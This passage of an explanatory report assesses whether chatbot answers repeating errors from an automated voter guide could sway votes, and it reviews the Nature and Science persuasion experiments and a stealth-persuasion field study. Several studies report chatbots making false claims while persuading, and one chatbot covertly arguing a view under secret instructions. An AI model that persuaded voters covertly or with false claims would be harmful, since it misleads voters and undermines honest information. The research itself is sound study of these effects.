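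Peters and colleagues cite two European Union rules that explicitly mention elections. One is Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the risks they pose, including risks to elections. It applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated. Google's search engine is one, so its AI summaries are presumably covered. A separate chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates it.

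The other rule is Annex III of the EU's AI Act, which lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems intended to influence how people vote. A chatbot that recommends parties might qualify, but a general assistant that cites a poor voter guide probably would not, because nobody built it to influence votes. An amendment postponed the duties for listed systems to December 2027, The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

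Neither EU rule specifies which sources a company must cite, and neither protects voters in Ohio or Texas unless a company makes the same changes everywhere. Peters and colleagues add that this use of AI has no standard audit, so a company required to assess its effect on elections can largely choose its own test.

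## Whether chatbot answers change votes

Large experiments published in both Nature and Science in December 2025 found that a single conversation with a chatbot can shift people's political opinions. However, the researchers had told their chatbots to persuade people, and nobody is known to have given that instruction to the chatbots that cited the Ballot Brief.

### Chatbots that argued for a candidate

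The Nature study, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, concerned real elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the study's main experiment, in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which was told to be respectful, rely on facts and tailor its arguments to the person's political preferences.

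The conversations raised support for the candidate the model argued for by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, more than the average political advertisement does. Roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect was larger among people who had opposed the candidate than among existing supporters, and larger when the model discussed policies rather than personality.

A three-point shift on this scale is likely to change the votes only of people near the middle, and few voters were undecided between Harris and Trump. Someone who moves from 20 to 23 still prefers the other candidate, so a three-point shift does not mean three more votes in every hundred.

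The researchers ran similar experiments around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that chatbots in all three countries moved people towards the candidate they had liked less. Another experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, found double-digit effects. Ballot measures have no party label, and many voters had probably given this one little thought, so they had less reason to resist the chatbot's arguments.

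### Persuasion and accuracy

The Science study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covered political issues instead of candidates. It included three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models and rated the statement again. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

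The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average chatbot version shifted opinions by 9.4 points. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted them by 11.8 points. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed with the statement. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

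Facts worked better than psychological techniques. Models told to supply information shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only "Be as persuasive as you can". Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Across the different instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

However, many of those claims were wrong. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The Nature study also found that chatbots made inaccurate claims, and that those supporting right-leaning candidates made considerably more.

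The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A model that tries to produce 25 claims in one conversation may run out of good ones and start making inaccurate claims.

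This is only partly reassuring, because a false claim may persuade as well as a true one. If the figure of 0.3 points per claim applied to candidates, the Ballot Brief's error about Jon Husted would shift a reader's opinion of him by about 0.3 points out of 100. This estimate is very rough because the figure comes from long arguments about policy and is the same for every claim. A false accusation of abuse, like the one against James Talarico, would surely have a larger effect than a mistake about a bill.

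### How an ordinary answer differs

Copilot was answering a question, not campaigning for Husted, when it repeated the error about him. An ordinary answer may include points for and against a candidate, whereas everything in the experimental conversations pushed in one direction. Ordinary answers are also shorter than those conversations, though a short text can persuade too. In the Science study, a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points more than the message did.

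The participants also talked about politics because researchers had recruited them to, and both studies measured people's stated opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that models that hid their aim could persuade people to sign real British petitions. Signing a petition is an action rather than an opinion, but it takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to stop supporting a candidate.

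In one respect, an ordinary chatbot answer could be more influential than the AI in the Nature study. Participants in that study knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). A voter who looks up a candidate expects neutral information and so has less reason to be on guard.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how much suspicion of bias weakens a chatbot's influence. They had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. Telling participants in a short message that the model was biased against their party made the correction 28% less effective. Because most of the effect remained, a chatbot that warned voters about a partisan source might not stop them from absorbing the source's claims.

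### A field experiment during the 2026 campaign

The best evidence about everyday use comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned the voters to three groups for eight weeks, from 5 August to 28 September.

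For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the chatbot without these instructions, and one of them ended with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) The researchers also treated a survey question about a payment of $1,500 a month as an imaginary ballot measure. Hidden persuasion changed 1 vote in 100, too few to distinguish from no effect, and the open conversation changed 21 in 100.

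In the hidden-persuasion group, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Sentences that named basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical conversation with hidden persuasion, compared with 212 in one with open persuasion.

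This result is only partly relevant to voter guides. Someone who asks about a candidate has already raised the subject, so the chatbot does not need to bring it up. But a wrong detail in the answer is brief, like the hidden arguments, and may not even be an argument. Velez and colleagues suggest that biased sources could have larger effects than those they measured, but they did not test this. Users of the secretly persuasive chatbot also rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, but a mistake about a candidate's committee post would give them no such sign of bias.

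The study also cites an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September. Only about 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. These figures are consistent with Pew's finding that 8% of adults used chatbots for election information, because a person who asks one question about the ballot may have a hundred other conversations that month.

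### From a wrong profile to a changed vote

An error on the Ballot Brief can change a vote only if several things happen in turn. The table shows how much is known about each.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A candidate's profile contains an error | The Washington Post found "numerous mistakes", but the published extracts give no error rate |
| A chatbot repeats the error | One likely case, Copilot's answer about Husted |
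| A voter in that race sees the answer | No published count |
| The voter believes it | No test with the Ballot Brief's errors |
| The voter's preference changes | 2 to 3 points in the Harris and Trump experiment, with a chatbot told to persuade, according to Vargiu and Nai |
| The change lasts until the voter votes | About a third of the effect remained after a month in that experiment, and 36% to 42% in the one by Hackenburg and colleagues |
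| The voter chooses a different candidate | No published measurement |

Some people drop out at every step, so the number of changed votes must be much smaller than the number of wrong answers. The loss over time may matter less than it appears to from the table, because many people consult a voter guide with a postal ballot in front of them. If they vote straight away, an impression only has to last a few minutes.

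The ballot prevents some of the harm. An Iowan who expected to see Chuck Grassley's name would not find it there. But a ballot doesn't list the bills a candidate has supported, so it can't correct an error like the one about Husted.

### The case for scepticism

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that people have overestimated AI's influence on election results. Their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute appeared five months before the *Nature* and *Science* studies, but much of its argument rests on older research about campaigns.

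That research shows how hard it is to change votes on purpose. Kalla and the political scientist David Broockman reviewed 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, then ran nine more. In both sets, the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. In a separate study, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. If professionals with large budgets change so few votes, an accidental mistake in a chatbot's answer is unlikely to change more.

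Simon and Altay add that people hear inaccurate statements from friends and colleagues all the time without dramatically changing their political views. Party loyalty affects how voters interpret new information, and most voters also encounter other sources. Research on fact-checking finds that corrections reliably reduce false beliefs but barely affect how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. A new false belief may therefore also have little effect on feelings or votes, although a bad first impression can persist after the false claim is corrected.

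This argument is convincing for a race like Husted's. Ohio's Senate candidates had party labels and extensive news coverage, and few people would choose between them because of one bill.

The December 2025 experiments don't refute it, because they show the effect of a persuasive conversation, not how often one happens. It is also unclear whether chatbots persuade better than advertisements. Vargiu and Nai compare the Nature results with averages from earlier advertising studies. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports a single experiment that randomly assigned people to a chatbot or a 30- to 60-second campaign video. Across three policies, the two were about equally persuasive. This design is better, though the result may not hold for candidates.

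The sceptical argument about attention applies less well when chatbots retrieve text from the web. Simon and Altay reason that misleading AI content has to compete for people's limited time, and that most people get political news from a few sources they trust. On this view, an obscure website would have little influence because hardly anyone would read it. But a chatbot can put that website's text in front of people who have never heard of the site, as it apparently did with the Ballot Brief, and those people only have to trust the chatbot.

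### Little-known local candidates

The sceptics' evidence is also weakest for the races where chatbots have the fewest sources. The average effect of zero comes from general elections, where most voters can rely on a party label. Many school board and judicial elections have no party labels on the ballot, and a voter may know nothing about the candidates. Simon and Altay accept that AI-generated content could have a stronger impact in data voids. They doubt that it would outperform authentic content even there, but hardly any authentic content exists for some county offices.

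Several results support this concern. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which information about candidates was more persuasive when voters knew less about them. In the Nature study, the effect on the Massachusetts ballot measure was several times the effect on support for Harris or Trump. When a question is unfamiliar, modest changes of opinion can also change many votes. In the basic income experiment, the open conversation moved people by about an eighth of the length of the opinion scale, yet it changed 21 imaginary votes in 100, probably because many people had been close to the dividing line.

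None of these studies involved a local candidate, however, and the number of voters affected could still be tiny. Suppose 10,000 people vote in a county commission race and 8% of them, or 800, use chatbots for election information. If a quarter of those ask about this race, and 30% of the answers repeat the same error, 60 people see it. If one in ten of them switches to the other candidate, 6 votes change and the margin moves by 12, which would decide only an extremely close race. Apart from Pew's 8%, these numbers are invented, and some are probably too high.

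But an automated voter guide covers thousands of local races, and some of them are that close. Errors that help Republicans in one county and Democrats in another might cancel out in a national total, but not within a single race.

### What is known about November 2026

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured whether chatbot answers changed votes in the midterms, because of the Ballot Brief or for any other reason. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported a month before the election that some voters were using AI to research their ballots and choose candidates. Chatbots therefore had an opportunity to influence votes, but the report does not show that they did.

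Velez and colleagues ran their experiment during the campaign, but they ended it about five weeks before election day and asked about a policy that was not on the ballot. In the 2024 BallotBot experiment, participants were asked how they had voted, but the chatbot used accurate official text, so the experiment could not show what effect an inaccurate source would have.

The effect of chatbot answers on votes is hard to study because the ballot is secret. Public records show who voted but not for whom, so researchers have to rely on what people tell them. Researchers also cannot ethically give voters false information about real candidates just before an election.

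An AI company could avoid that problem by excluding a doubtful website from searches for a random half of its users. Researchers could then ask both groups how they voted in races where the website made errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point in an evenly divided race, they would need about 39,000 people in each group. Few local races have that many voters who ask a chatbot about them, so researchers would have to combine results from many races.
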